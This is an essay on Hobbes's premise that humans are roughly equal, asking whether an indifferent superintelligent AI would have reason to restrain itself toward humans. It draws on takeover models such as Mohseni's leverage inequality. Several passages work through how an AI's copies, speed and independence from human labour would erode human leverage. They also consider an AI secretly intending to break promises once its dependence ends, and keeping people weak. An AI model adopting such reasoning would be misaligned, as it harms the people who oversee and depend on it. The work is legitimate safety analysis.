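# Hobbes's rough-equality premise and its failure between humans and superhuman agents

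## Hobbes's argument and the question about superhuman agents

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people should submit to a government. One of his premises is that humans are roughly equal in power, since even the weakest can kill the strongest. He concluded that everyone, including the strong, does better by accepting limits on what they may do to each other. The premise is plausible among humans, but much less plausible between a person and a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans and human organisations at nearly every task. If such an AI had nothing to fear from humans, would Hobbes's argument still give it a reason to restrain itself towards them?

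### Life without a common power

Hobbes lived through the political collapse that led to the English Civil War. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he came to think that even the most oppressive government does less harm than a civil war, and he looked for rational principles that would keep a state from falling apart from within. To find them, he asked what life would be like with no government.

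Hobbes used the phrase "the condition of mere nature" for life without a common power able to enforce rules. Later writers usually call it the "state of nature", a term that covers any agents with no such power over them. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that this condition is a state of war, though people need not fight every day. He compared war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. People want the same things and cannot all have them. They distrust each other, so the safest course is often to strike first. Some also fight over slights. Nobody has much reason to plant or build, because others may take the results.

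Hobbes did not believe that the whole world had ever lived in a state of nature. He gave kings as one example of parties who do. They have no ruler above them, so they keep forts, guns and spies along each other's frontiers while their subjects get on with their work. The state of nature is a relation between particular parties, and two parties can be in it while each keeps order at home. An AI that no court or army could control would be in a state of nature with humanity, even if human society otherwise carried on as before.

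Three more of Hobbes's terms come from the next chapter, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*. The right of nature is each agent's liberty to use its power as it judges best for its own preservation. Almost anything might help someone survive, so Hobbes concluded that in the state of nature everyone has a right to everything, even to other people's bodies. Laws of nature are rules, found by reason, for preserving oneself, chiefly by seeking peace. A covenant is an agreement in which at least one side trusts the other to perform later. Without a government, covenants of mutual trust are fragile because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, so Hobbes wanted a common power strong enough to make people keep their word.

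### From equality to restraint

With these terms in place, the argument has four steps.

1. People are roughly equal in power. However strong someone is, others can kill him by stealth or by joining forces.
2. So where no common power protects people, nobody can make himself safe by his own strength or cleverness.
3. So while everyone keeps an unlimited liberty to do as he likes, everyone is in danger, and each would gain if all gave up the same part of that liberty.
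4. So reason recommends that each person restrain himself, on condition that the others do the same. Nobody has a reason to do it alone, since he would only make himself easy prey.

The argument relies on equality to get from step 1 to step 2. Suppose one party could sleep unguarded among all the rest and come to no harm. Step 2 would be false of that party, though still true of everyone else. Step 3 would then fail for it too, at least as far as safety goes, because the others would be giving up a liberty to attack that had never put it in danger. The weaker parties would still have good reason to make peace among themselves, but the argument would no longer give the invulnerable party a reason to join them.

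Hobbes also needed rough equality to explain why people should keep their agreements. In *Of Other Lawes of Nature* he imagined a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever he gains by it, particularly when the gain would put him beyond other people's power. Hobbes replied that nobody can hope to survive a state of war without allies, and that a man who lets it be known that he cheats his allies can keep them only through their mistakes. This is a good answer to a human, but it is hard to see what force it has for an agent that needs no allies. Hobbes dealt separately with irresistible power, which all others together could not resist. Scholars dispute how literally he meant the claim of equality.

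### Morality as a bargain

Hobbesian contractarianism is the view that moral duties are the restraints self-interested agents would each gain by accepting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson on the two motives for accepting them: other people can hurt us, and we can all benefit from cooperating with them. Contractualism, which descends from Immanuel Kant, is a different view despite its similar name. It bases morality on principles that one could justify to each person. On that view, weakness does not by itself exclude anyone from morality.

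On the Hobbesian view, each party to the agreement has to gain from including every other, so someone who can neither contribute anything nor make trouble has no obvious place in it. Philosophers have mostly debated this problem with severely disabled people and animals in mind, but a superintelligence would extend it to everybody. Whether Hobbes himself was this kind of contractarian is a separate question, and most scholars now reject the old reading that he thought people always act from self-interest.

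A Hobbesian reasoner restrains itself towards others only when doing so serves its own ends. Those ends need not include survival for its own sake, or anything people would recognise as selfish. An agent that wanted only to prove as many theorems as possible could be a Hobbesian reasoner. The hard case is a reasoner that does not care about humans, since one that did would have a reason to spare them however weak they were.

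This describes a type of agent and does not predict what AI systems will be like. Future systems may care about people, follow rules that their developers trained into them, or lack stable goals. The type is worth studying because, if even an indifferent agent would have reason to leave humans alone, human safety would not depend entirely on giving AI the right values.

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, argued that a machine could be a party to such a bargain. A system able to compare future courses of action, make commitments and regulate its behaviour accordingly would be capable of something like social-contract reasoning, whether or not it had feelings. He compared such systems to governments and corporations, which have their own aims and with which people manage to negotiate. Kiener, in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, adds that Hobbes defined reason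 as "reckoning", a kind of adding and subtracting that machines can also do. But Kiener cautions that an AI system's interests may not be interests in the usual sense, and that it is unclear how anyone could hold it to account.

The comparison with corporations has a gap that matters more here than those reservations. Corporations need staff, customers and courts, so people always have some power over them, but people might have none over a superintelligence. Kiener notes that Railton's lectures were mainly concerned with the partly intelligent systems already in use, not with a superintelligence of this kind.

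### The argument under test

The worry can now be put as an argument.

1. An agent owes others restraint only where restraint pays.
2. Restraint pays only towards those with threat capacity, sabotage power or trading value.
3. Humans would have none of these against a vastly superior AI.
4. So such an AI would owe humans nothing.

*Threat capacity* is the ability to kill, disable or seriously harm the other party. A burglar who could easily overpower a householder will still avoid her house if he knows she keeps a loaded gun.

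*Sabotage power* is the ability to destroy or withhold things another party wants, even without being able to defeat that party. For example, a bookkeeper who alone knows the payroll password poses no physical danger to her employer, but it would be foolish to fire her the day before wages are due because she could withhold the password.

A party's *trading value* is what another party gains by dealing with it, compared with that other party's best alternative, including seizure. A customer who could take a market trader's apples unpunished gains nothing by paying for them, however good they are. A useful party therefore has trading value only if dealing with it leaves the other party better off than robbing it, forcing it to work or replacing it.

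Premise 3 does not follow from the failure of rough equality alone. Equality, in the sense that matters to Hobbes, fails once one side can feel safe from the other, but the weaker side can still have leverage. A landowner with a hundred armed men has little to fear from the only midwife in the valley, but he still has reason to treat her well because it would be hard to force her to do good work.

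Several writers have discussed the loss of equality without settling what happens to leverage. Hibbard, in *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, expects AI and human enhancement to divide people. The rich would buy more intelligence, use it to grow richer and buy still more, until they spoke languages that the rest could never learn. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, finds that theories of government also assume roughly comparable minds. Rost applied six tests, including accountability, to an imagined superintelligent authority and found structural failures on four. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) applied Hobbes to AI agents learning alongside one another and judged it very plausible that his equality holds for them. This need not conflict with the other two papers, because two AI systems could be each other's equals while both stand far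 above any human.

The bluntest statement of premise 3 is in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It describes an imaginary city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The humans who live there would soon hold nearly all the real power despite those laws. The example is persuasive about legal rights that no power backs. But mice cannot make an agreement, carry out a threat or do paid work, so the example assumes what premise 3 has to establish, that the weaker side has no leverage.

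*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accepts that humans and AIs might reach a mutually beneficial agreement, but compares AI to an invasive species because developers are building it to do what people now do. An AI that replaces people has less need of them than one with a different way of life, to which they might remain useful.

On the other side, *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" in which AI systems would become legal persons, pay taxes and bear liability. It aims to design institutions under which following the rules is the best strategy for both humans and AIs. It accepts much of premises 1 and 2 and tries to make premise 3 false. Whether this could work against a superintelligence depends on what humans could still contribute to the arrangement, and making AIs legal persons does not give humans anything to contribute.

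Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, has turned something close to the whole argument into a model. Humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Let *x* be the share that humans need in order to be as well off as they were before AI. Let *θ* be the AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without them. Let *γ* be the damage that humans could do if bargaining broke down, again as a fraction of the AI's full output. An AI that does not care about humans will agree to leave them more than they need only if

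*x* < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*.

The term in brackets is what the AI gains from human cooperation, which roughly covers trading value and the power to withhold. The last term covers threats and destruction. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before, under the formula Mohseni uses for human welfare. If the AI could produce 90% of its output without people, and they could destroy another 5%, their leverage would be 10% plus 5%, or 15%, which is less than the 25% they need. If resources became ten times as productive, people would need only 10%, and 15% could be enough, provided that keeping human workers and institutions going took no more than that.

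The model is good support for something like premise 2, but it does not show that premise 3 is true, because Mohseni assumes that human leverage fades as AI grows more capable. The standard is also higher than the argument requires. People whose standard of living falls might still have enough leverage to make some restraint worth the AI's while, whereas under premise 3 they would have none.

The conclusion that the AI would owe humans nothing does not mean that it would attack them. Mohseni grants that an AI able to get everything it wants without taking what humans have could leave them alone. The danger comes from goals that more land, energy and material would always help achieve.

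### What could count as evidence

Premise 1 is a claim about what duties are, so no experiment could refute it. The relevant considerations are Hobbes's own text, which may not support the premise, and philosophical argument about whether a system that excludes the powerless counts as morality.

Premise 2 is partly a matter of definition, since a Hobbesian reasoner looks only to its own ends. But the list of three kinds of leverage could be incomplete. An AI might spare humans because other AIs would punish it if it didn't, or because it was unsure of its own strength. Formal models of conflict and trade are the best tools for finding such reasons, because researchers can use them to work out exactly when an indifferent agent gains by holding back.

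Premise 3 is a factual claim about a situation that has not yet arisen, so all the evidence for it is indirect. Models also help, but only as far as their assumptions about human leverage are realistic. In some historical cases, one people had overwhelming power over another, but both sides were human, and the stronger usually wanted labour or land that only the weaker could provide or give up. Researchers can put people or current AI models in charge of a weaker party and record what they do, but neither necessarily resembles a Hobbesian reasoner. The most direct evidence is an inventory of what AI systems now depend on people for, such as chips, electricity and repairs. Because this dependence can change, Premise 3 could be plainly false in 2026 and become true later, once machines can provide these things for themselves.

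## What Hobbes meant by natural equality

Hobbes argued for natural equality in three books, written over about eleven years. His evidence hardly changed, but he drew a different conclusion from it each time.

In *The Elements of Law* (1640), Hobbes wrote that people "of mature age" differ little in strength or knowledge, and that a weaker person can easily destroy a stronger one because it takes little force to end a life. He concluded that people "ought to admit amongst themselves equality", not that they are equal. He considered anyone who claims no more than equality to be moderate.

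In *De Cive* (1642) Hobbes went further and defined equals as those who can do equal things to each other. Killing is the greatest thing one person can do to another, so people who can kill each other are equals. The human body is brittle, and when it dies, strength and wisdom die with it. He now said outright that all men are equal by nature, and that the inequality we see comes from civil law.

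Hobbes stated the premise more cautiously in *Leviathan*, in the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind*. He granted that some people are plainly stronger or quicker than others, but thought the overall difference was too small for anyone to claim a benefit that others could not claim just as well. This claim is about what the strong can get others to accept, so it could be true even if the strong usually won their fights.

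### How the weak can kill the strong

*Leviathan* also names two ways the weakest can kill the strongest: "secret machination" and "confederacy". Machination is plotting. A poisoner or ambusher only has to catch the victim off guard, not win a fight. Confederacy is alliance with others in the same danger, and a bully who threatens everyone gives them all a reason to combine against him.

Hobbes's early critics saw that the strong can also use cunning and allies. The political theorist Kinch Hoekstra collects their objections in *Hobbesian Equality*, a chapter of Lloyd's *Hobbes Today* (2013). James Tyrrell pointed out in 1692 that a strong man may also be cunning and may ally himself with equally strong men, which would make the inequality greater than before. William Lucy complained in 1657 that, if allies count, a fly is anyone's equal, since enough flies can do anything. Hoekstra adds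 that if the weak need allies to bring down a strong man, they are not his equals as individuals.

He also notes that the argument covers individuals, not groups. Hobbes could hardly have believed that any state can easily destroy any other. This limits what Hobbes's premise can show about AI, because humanity facing a superintelligence would be more like a small country facing an empire than like one man facing another.

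Being able to kill someone does not necessarily make him peaceful. In the marginal headings of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that equality leads to "diffidence", meaning distrust, and that distrust leads to war. If humans could threaten an AI, the AI would likewise have a reason to strike first as well as a reason to make peace.

### Equality of mind

Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in body. He set aside eloquence and similar skills, along with science, by which he meant reasoning from general rules. Few people have science, he said, and nobody is born with it. That left prudence, which he equated with experience. He argued that in equal time, people gain equal experience of whatever they attend to equally.

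Hobbes expected his readers to doubt that people are equally wise, since almost everyone thinks himself wiser than the crowd. He took this as further proof of equality, writing that there is ordinarily no better sign that something has been divided equally than that everyone is content with his share.

This is a poor argument, because Hobbes had just said that people misjudge their own wisdom, so their contentment is no evidence of how much they have. Hoekstra remarks that many people think themselves unusually attractive, but it does not follow that they are all equally good-looking. He suspects that Hobbes was joking at the expense of readers, who show their own conceit when they laugh at other people's.

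Hobbes's point about experience is better, but he weakened it himself. In a passage of *The Elements of Law* that Hoekstra quotes, he wrote that people of quick imagination are more prudent than slow ones because "they observe more in less time". So equal time gives equal prudence only to minds that work at about the same speed.

Hobbes had another reason to be unimpressed by superior intellect. He wrote in *The Elements of Law* that the coarser wits had mostly beaten the finer ones in civil wars. Even a brilliant man needs other people to fight for him. This is a fair warning against equating intelligence with power. It would apply to an AI that could only give advice, but much less to a superintelligence, which would presumably also be better at recruiting, organising and fighting.

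In 2011, Hibbard offered a simpler test of whether minds are roughly equal, noting that English speakers can learn French and that people everywhere share the same daily skills. His main fear was an alliance between AI and the rich and powerful, rather than an AI acting alone. He expected politics to favour such an alliance, though he also expected politicians to support designs that stop AI from taking control of everyone. The alliance would weaken confederacy as well as equality of mind. Hobbes's weak parties combine because they are all in the same danger, and they would not be if some of them sided with the machines.

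### A fact, a belief or a rule

Scholars disagree about what kind of claim Hobbes was making. The traditional view is that he was stating a fact. *Equality and Unsociability* (2023) states this view as the claim that all adult men and women in the state of nature have roughly equal powers. The definition in *De Cive* is the best evidence for this reading. Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, gives a more careful version, in which people differ but their differences never produce a stable hierarchy. The strong remain vulnerable, people who are weak in one way may be strong in another, and hardly anyone accepts that he is inferior.

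Hobbes himself supplied much of the evidence against the factual reading. He said that human nature consists of strength, experience, reason and passion, and Hoekstra, in his chapter for *Hobbes Today*, shows that Hobbes described people as unequal in all four. François Peleau, a young French admirer, made much the same objection in a 1656 letter to Hobbes, citing the ill, the insane, the foolish and the very timid.

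The ability to kill does not make people equal either, if some are better at it. In Hoekstra's example, Alpha would win six in ten fights to the death with Gamma. If both know this, Alpha will take what he wants and Gamma will back away. Tyrrell gave the example of Pope Adrian IV, who was said to have choked on a fly in his drink. If the fly had meant to kill him, Hobbes's definition would make it the Pope's equal.

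Hoekstra rejects a defence of the definition that treats death as infinitely bad, because people do not value their lives that way. On this defence, a one-in-ten chance of death is as bad as a nine-in-ten chance, so Alpha and Gamma would be equal for practical purposes however lopsided the odds. But people cross busy roads to buy sweeter fruit, and Hobbes knew that some prefer death to dishonour.

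A more modest claim still holds, that even the strong cannot expect to survive a long run of violent encounters. If Alpha has only a one-in-ten chance of dying in each fight, he is more likely to be dead than alive after seven fights, and his chance of being alive after fifty is about half of one per cent. The strong should therefore also prefer a government to the state of nature. Hoekstra thinks Hobbes's argument depends on this shared preference, which requires everyone to be vulnerable, though not equally so.

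On another reading, people fight because they believe they are at least as good as their neighbours, whether or not they are right. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes moved from equality of ability to "equality of hope" in getting what one wants, and Hoekstra argues that the hope explains the conflict. Equal abilities need not produce equal hopes, and unequal people can hope for the same thing. If two men both expect to get the same field, they will fight over it even if one of them is sure to lose.

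The remaining possibility is that equality is a *rule for peace*. Its best support is the ninth law of nature in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, which requires everyone to acknowledge others as equals by nature. Hobbes called the breach of this law pride. He was arguing against Aristotle, who held that some people are by nature fit to command and others to serve. Hobbes replied that very few people are so foolish that they would not rather govern themselves. He argued that people should acknowledge equality even if nature has made them unequal, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms.

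Risse (2020), in *Dangerous Science*, sets out a reading on which people are not equal but have good reason to recognise each other as equals, because otherwise they would never stop fighting over who is superior. Hoekstra defends this reading at length and does not think it requires anyone to lie. Saying "nice to meet you" is courteous even if the listener isn't sure the speaker means it, and calling someone an equal can be an offer of peace in the same way.

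The rule reading explains the most. It accounts for the words "ought to admit" and for Hobbes's insistence on equality after he had granted so much inequality. It also helps with a tension Izukura describes in *Hobbes on Human Equality*, that equality seems to be both a cause of war and a condition of peace. On this reading, vulnerability and conceit lead people to fight, and they make peace by treating one another as equals.

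But the rule depends on the other two readings. It gives the strong a reason to be modest only because the weak *believe* they deserve better and *can* do some damage if they do not get it.

Hoekstra also quotes a different explanation from S. A. Lloyd, who argues that we have to assume rough equality because otherwise some people would dominate the rest and become natural rulers. The state of nature would then turn into a government without any agreement among equals. On this view, equality is partly a condition of the thought experiment, and Hobbes needed a separate account of what happens without it, which he gave in his remarks on irresistible power.

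### When the stronger party needs no peace

If equality is a rule for peace, greater strength alone would not exempt an AI from it, since Hobbes wrote the rule for unequals too. The AI would have to show that the reason for the rule does not apply to it. In *De Cive*, the reason is that unequal people are likely to fight over power, so they must esteem each other as equals to get peace. This assumes that the stronger party has something to lose from the fight, which is not true of one that nobody can endanger. Hoekstra accepts a limit of this kind. He thinks Hobbes's argument depends on there being no natural inequalities that are "overwhelming, widespread, and manifest".

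The word "manifest" leaves humans some hope, because Hobbes thought that people often find out who is stronger only by fighting. An AI could be safe from humans without knowing it, and might hold back rather than risk a fight. This reason for restraint is real but fragile, because the AI could study human defences, run simulations and test its strength in small ways until it had little doubt.

Human pride might also give humans some protection. Hobbes observed that most people would rather risk their lives than leave an insult unavenged, so humans might fight a war they were bound to lose. An AI that needed their factories intact would be wise not to provoke them, but it would be sparing them because of the factories. If humans controlled nothing it wanted, their anger would do it very little harm.

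Obeying the rule would also mean giving people equal benefit and respect, since Hobbes wrote in *The Elements of Law* that no one can acknowledge another's equal worth without giving him both. He held that people who make peace keep the right to defend their bodies, and to have fire, water, air, a place to live and everything else necessary for life. A king loses nothing by letting his subjects breathe, but an AI that wanted as much land and energy as possible would have to give up some of what it wanted to respect these rights. It might try flattery instead, but Hoekstra doubts that a show of equality can last without equal benefits.

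None of this affects someone who obeys the law of nature for reasons other than prudence. Hoekstra describes Hobbes's requirement as moral and religious as well as prudential, and a person who accepts it as God's command has reason to respect even the helpless. A Hobbesian reasoner has only the prudential reason, so it should treat humans as equals only if it would lose more by not doing so.

### The human facts behind the premise

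Alpha's bad prospects depend on the assumption that his risk stays the same from one fight to the next. Suppose instead that each victory halved his risk, so that his chance of dying was 10% in the first fight, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and so on. His chance of surviving an endless series of fights would then be about 81%. Hobbes knew that power can grow in this way. In a passage of *Leviathan* that Hoekstra quotes, he compared it to a heavy body that moves faster the further it goes.

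Yet Hobbes wrote in *De Cive* that in the state of nature it would be a miracle for even the strongest man to die of old age. He was probably right about humans, because several ordinary facts keep everyone at some risk of being killed. Few of these facts would apply to a software agent that can be copied and runs much faster than a brain.

A person has only one body, so a single blow can destroy all their strength and wisdom. An agent with copies elsewhere loses only some hardware and perhaps its latest memories when one copy is destroyed. Suppose it has twenty copies, and attackers have a 90% chance of destroying any one of them. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all twenty is only about 12%. But copies of the same program have the same flaws, so an attack that exploited one flaw might work on every copy at once, and the chance of destroying them all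 would again be near 90%. Copying therefore protects an agent well against bombs and fires, but less well against a weakness in its own code.

Everyone is helpless for several hours a day while asleep. Hobbes reminded his readers that they lock their doors at night, even in a country with laws and police. A ruler can post guards but has to trust them. As Hoekstra notes, a king's footman can poison him and his chambermaid can stab him in his sleep. Software does not need sleep. Its hardware needs maintenance, but some copies could keep watch while others were offline, and it would not have to rely on guards with ambitions of their own.

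Age will make even the strongest man feeble in forty years, when children who fear him now will be in their prime, so his enemies can wait. A program does not wear out, although the chips it runs on do. It can move to new chips as long as it can get them, so waiting would help its enemies only if they could cut off the supply. A newer and better system might still overtake it, but that would help humans only if the new system were on their side.

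Hobbes claimed that equal time gives people equal prudence because prudence comes from experience. This assumes that they think at similar speeds, so it fails between humans and much faster agents. An agent that thought a hundred times faster than a person could do a century's thinking in a year. If a thousand copies worked at different jobs and pooled what they learned, they could collect a thousand years of experience in the same year. Some experience would still take time, because a crop needs a season to grow however fast the farmer thinks. But speed would matter a great deal in a conspiracy against such an agent, since the plotters would need weeks to agree on a plan and the agent might need only minutes to respond once it noticed.

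A large enough difference in minds may matter more than a difference in speed. Rost uses "cognitive comparability" to mean the similarity of mind that theories of government assume. He calls the gap radical when overseers can no longer judge the stronger party's performance for themselves. Central banks are his example of a gap that is not radical. A bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question its officials and replace them. If legislators could not tell good policy from bad, these checks would all weaken together, because each depends on that judgement.

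Machination and confederacy might weaken together for a similar reason. Plotters have to know when their target is off guard, and allies have to agree that they are in danger. An AI that people could not understand might hide both its vulnerable moments and the danger it posed. But Rost is writing about governing a superior mind, which can be much harder than harming one. A servant can poison a king without understanding statecraft. Similarly, people who could no longer tell whether an AI was keeping its promises might still know enough to cut off its electricity.

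Hobbes's answer to the Foole, that nobody survives a state of war without allies, may not hold for an agent with copies. The copies could be its allies if they all wanted the same thing, and it might find more among other AIs. But the agent would also need chips and electricity, and copying its program would not reproduce the factories that make its hardware. As long as people make the chips and run the power stations, the agent depends on them, even if it never sleeps or ages and has many bodies.

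## What Hobbes said about unequal power

Hobbes also considered an agent that needs nobody and that nobody can endanger. His main example was God. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, he asked what gives God the right to rule people and make them suffer. He answered that the right comes only from God's "irresistible power", not from a duty to obey God out of gratitude for being created.

In *De Cive*, Hobbes argued that if one man had been so strong that everyone else acting together could not resist him, he would have had no reason to give up the right to all things that nature gives everyone. He would therefore have kept the right to rule.

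### Why the irresistible keep their rights

The argument uses only what Hobbes had already said about the right of nature.

1. In the state of nature, everyone may do whatever he judges useful for his own preservation. This can include ruling other people.
2. Someone who has this right keeps it until he gives it up. Others may fight him, but they cannot cancel it.
3. People act voluntarily only for some good to themselves, so they give up a right only if they get something in return.
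4. Among equals, what they get is safety from one another.
5. An irresistible man is already safe from everyone, so he would get nothing in return.
6. So he has no reason to give up his right to rule, and he keeps it.

On Hobbes's account, everyone starts with a right to rule everyone else. Among equals the right is useless because nobody can enforce it for long, but a man whom nobody could resist could use it.

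A right of this kind is only a liberty. If two men in the state of nature both have a right to a field, neither has a duty to keep off it. The six steps therefore show that the irresistible man does no wrong by ruling, but not that anyone else has to obey him.

Hobbes had a separate argument for obedience, based on weakness. He wrote in *De Cive* that fear can take away a person's liberty as a physical barrier does, because a weaker party that despairs of resisting has to yield. In a footnote, he said that if there were two omnipotent beings, neither would have to obey the other, and he inferred that people are subject to God because they are not omnipotent. Most people would say that someone too weak to resist is forced to obey, not that they have a duty to.

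Hobbes accepted a harsh consequence of this view, which is that God may make people suffer even if they have not sinned. In the Bible, Job loses his children, his wealth and his health, and his friends conclude that he must have sinned. God does not accuse Job of any sin, but asks where he was when God made the earth. Hobbes took this answer to mean that God's right to make people suffer comes from his power. He added that God also afflicts animals, which cannot sin.

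The argument is weak at its first step. The right of nature is a right to preserve oneself, and Hobbes wrote in *De Cive* that it comes from our danger, which comes from our equality. Someone in no danger would seem to lack the basis for the right. Hobbes could reply that each person judges what his own preservation requires. But he also said that a man breaks the law of nature if he claims to need something for his safety without believing it. An agent sure that nobody could ever harm it could not honestly claim that it had to kill people to survive.

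This is a good objection to Hobbes, but it would not help the weak much. Hobbes defined injustice as the breaking of a covenant, so he held that someone in the state of nature can break the law of nature, and thereby offend God, without doing his victim any injustice. If an irresistible agent had made no covenant, its victims could not accuse it of injustice, even if it had no right to act as it did.

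### Conquerors and captives

Human conquerors are strong but not irresistible, because they remain vulnerable to the beaten people they live among. Hobbes said in *De Cive* that a conqueror may make the conquered choose between death and giving some security that they will obey in future. He said the same of a healthy man with a sick man in his power, and of an adult with a child. He thought it absurd to release a weak enemy and let him become a strong one.

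Before the conquered make any promise, the conqueror has a liberty to use force but they have no duty to obey. In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, "Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical," Hobbes insisted that this duty comes from a covenant and that victory alone does not create it. To save his life, the beaten man promises that the victor may use him at will, as long as the victor leaves him his life and the freedom to move about. Hobbes called a man who has made this promise a *servant*. The promise binds him even though he made it in fear of death, because fear also leads people to set up governments by agreement.

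The victor may use the servant's labour, goods and children whenever he likes, and in *De Cive* Hobbes allowed him to sell the servant or leave him to someone in a will. The victor promises very little in return. Surrender does not oblige him to spare anyone, though Hobbes allowed that he might promise to. A soldier who asks for quarter only delays his death while the victor decides. Even after the covenant, the servant must obey only while the master leaves him his life and liberty. If the master chains him up again, the servant's duty ends, but Hobbes would not say that the master has wronged him.

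Hobbes said that a captive in chains has made no covenant and owes his captor nothing, so he may justly break out and kill his captor. Chaining a man shows that the captor does not rely on his word. Baumgold (2013), in *"Trust" in Hobbes's Political Thought*, argues that this contrast between the trusted servant and the imprisoned slave is the key to what Hobbes meant by trust. She reads his account of conquest as a heavily revised version of the Roman justification of slavery.

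Hobbes did not say why a victor would trust his captives instead of keeping them in chains. A likely reason is that chained captives need guards and cannot plough a field or carry a message. A conqueror who can rely on his servants' promises gets more work from them and pays fewer guards.

An agent that could watch everyone with little effort would have less need of such promises, and it could also enforce any that people made. Hobbes came close to describing this in *De Cive*, in a passage about oaths. He imagined a man whom nobody could resist and from whom no subject could hide any malice. People would not need to swear by God when they made this man a promise, since he could punish every breach himself. Hobbes did not say what would secure this man's own promises to others, and it is hard to see what could.

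### Parents and infants

A newborn baby is even weaker than a prisoner. Hobbes thought that in the state of nature it belongs first to its mother, because it is in her power before anyone else's. She may raise it or abandon it. If she abandons it and a stranger saves it, the stranger gains the right to rule it, because that right comes from keeping the child alive rather than from giving birth to it.

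The child gains a duty to obey whoever preserved it. Hobbes based this duty on consent, arguing that we can suppose everyone promises obedience to a person with the power to save or destroy him. A baby's consent is a fiction, because Hobbes denied that anyone can make a covenant with animals, which lack speech and understanding, and a newborn lacks both too. The mother has not promised anything, and Hobbes only supposed that she raises the child on condition that it does not grow up to be her enemy.

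Hobbes never applied this argument to machines, but the people who build AI systems and supply their electricity are in the mother's position today, if anyone is. By his reasoning, they would be right to get some security for the future while they still have the advantage. He might even say that the system owed them obedience, if it could understand and accept such an arrangement. But an ordinary child grows up to be one adult among many and still needs other people. A superintelligence might not need anyone, and might then have no reason to keep a promise it made, or was presumed to have made, when it was weak.

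### The Foole's best case

This is close to the question Hobbes's Foole asks about breaking covenants. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, the Foole mentions the Roman god Jupiter, whom people worshipped as the avenger of injustice even though he had overthrown his father. The Foole asks whether it would be against reason to seize a kingdom unjustly if you were certain you would come to no harm.

Hobbes first narrowed the question to cases where the other side has already done its part, or where some power can force both sides to perform. He then replied that a known cheat cannot count on the allies he needs. This reply depends on the principle that a lucky escape does not make an action reasonable if it was likely to destroy the person who did it. A cheat whose allies happen to misjudge him has therefore still acted foolishly.

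Hobbes added that rebels who try to seize a throne cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and that if they do, they teach others to overthrow them in the same way.

These arguments are strong against a human usurper, but an irresistible agent, by definition, does not need allies for its defence. The rule about luck favours the Foole here, because if we should judge an action by the results one could reasonably expect, cheating would be reasonable for an agent that could reliably predict success. The warning about rebels also fails, unless someone else could become strong enough to follow the agent's example.

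Hobbes was answering a man who is still trying to gain power and needs helpers, so his reply may also apply to an AI that is becoming powerful but still depends on people. Suppose some engineers build chip factories for an AI in return for its promise to share the output. The engineers have done their part first, so this is the kind of covenant Hobbes defended. He would tell the AI to keep its promise because it will later need these engineers or others who have heard about the deal. But if the AI needed nothing more from anyone once the factories were built, it would no longer have this reason to keep its promise.

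The reply also depends on other people finding out. An AI that secretly intended to break its promise later would not have given anyone a reason to refuse to help it. Human plotters can hide their intentions too, but Hobbes could at least say that they will still need friends after they succeed.

### Cruelty and greed

Hobbes put limits on the strong, including some that require no covenant. Whether these limits would bind an agent with nothing to fear depends on his reasons for them.

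Hobbes's law against cruelty forbids revenge that looks only to past wrongs and serves no future good. In a note in *De Cive*, he said that this law holds even in war, like the law against drunkenness, because neither cruelty nor drunkenness helps anyone survive or make peace. He argued that hurting people for no purpose is contrary to reason and that it leads to war. An agent that could not lose a war need not worry about causing one, but purposeless cruelty would still be contrary to reason for it, since an AI with goals would waste time and energy by torturing people for nothing.

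Hobbes's law against cruelty rules out only pointless harm. It would not forbid an AI from draining a reservoir to cool its computers, however many people went thirsty, because the AI would be acting for a purpose.

Another of his laws tells people to accommodate themselves to others, and in particular not to keep things that they can do without and others need. Hobbes compared a person who keeps such things to a jagged stone that builders throw away because it takes up too much room in a wall. A superintelligence that took farmland it hardly needed would break this law. But the reason for obeying is that greedy people cause wars and get thrown out of society, and humans could not throw out a superintelligence.

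Hobbes held that the laws of nature always oblige people to want peace, but oblige them to act on those laws only when it is safe. Read literally, this binds the strong more tightly than the weak, because an irresistible agent is always safe and so should always act justly and mercifully. But Hobbes's explanation is that someone who has security and still breaks these laws is seeking war, and so his own destruction by violence, which is no threat to an agent that nobody can destroy.

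### A ruler's reasons to look after his subjects

Hobbes gave rulers a more practical reason for restraint. In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, he wrote that the good of the ruler and the people cannot be separated, because a ruler with weak subjects is weak himself. He made a similar point about conquerors in *De Cive*. Conquerors want subjects who are strong in body and mind and can serve them better, so failing to feed those subjects well would defeat their own purpose. Economists have since modeled rulers who spare their subjects for similar reasons. Hobbes also described rebellion as the natural punishment for rulers who govern negligently.

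This is a good reason for a king, whose army and taxes both come from his people. It would also be a good reason for an AI as long as people kept its power stations running. If machines did all the work, healthy and capable humans would add nothing to the AI's strength and might even be a nuisance, because they would be better at sabotage than sick and hungry ones. The same concern for its own power could then lead the AI to keep people weak.

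Hobbes also said that rulers have a duty to seek the safety of the people, by which he meant a reasonably contented life and not just survival. This duty covers people who are of no use to the ruler. Hobbes wanted the state to support by law people who cannot work because of an accident, instead of leaving them to private charity, and he did not say that the state would get anything back. This is the best evidence in his political writings that weak people can have a place in a Hobbesian state even if they contribute nothing.

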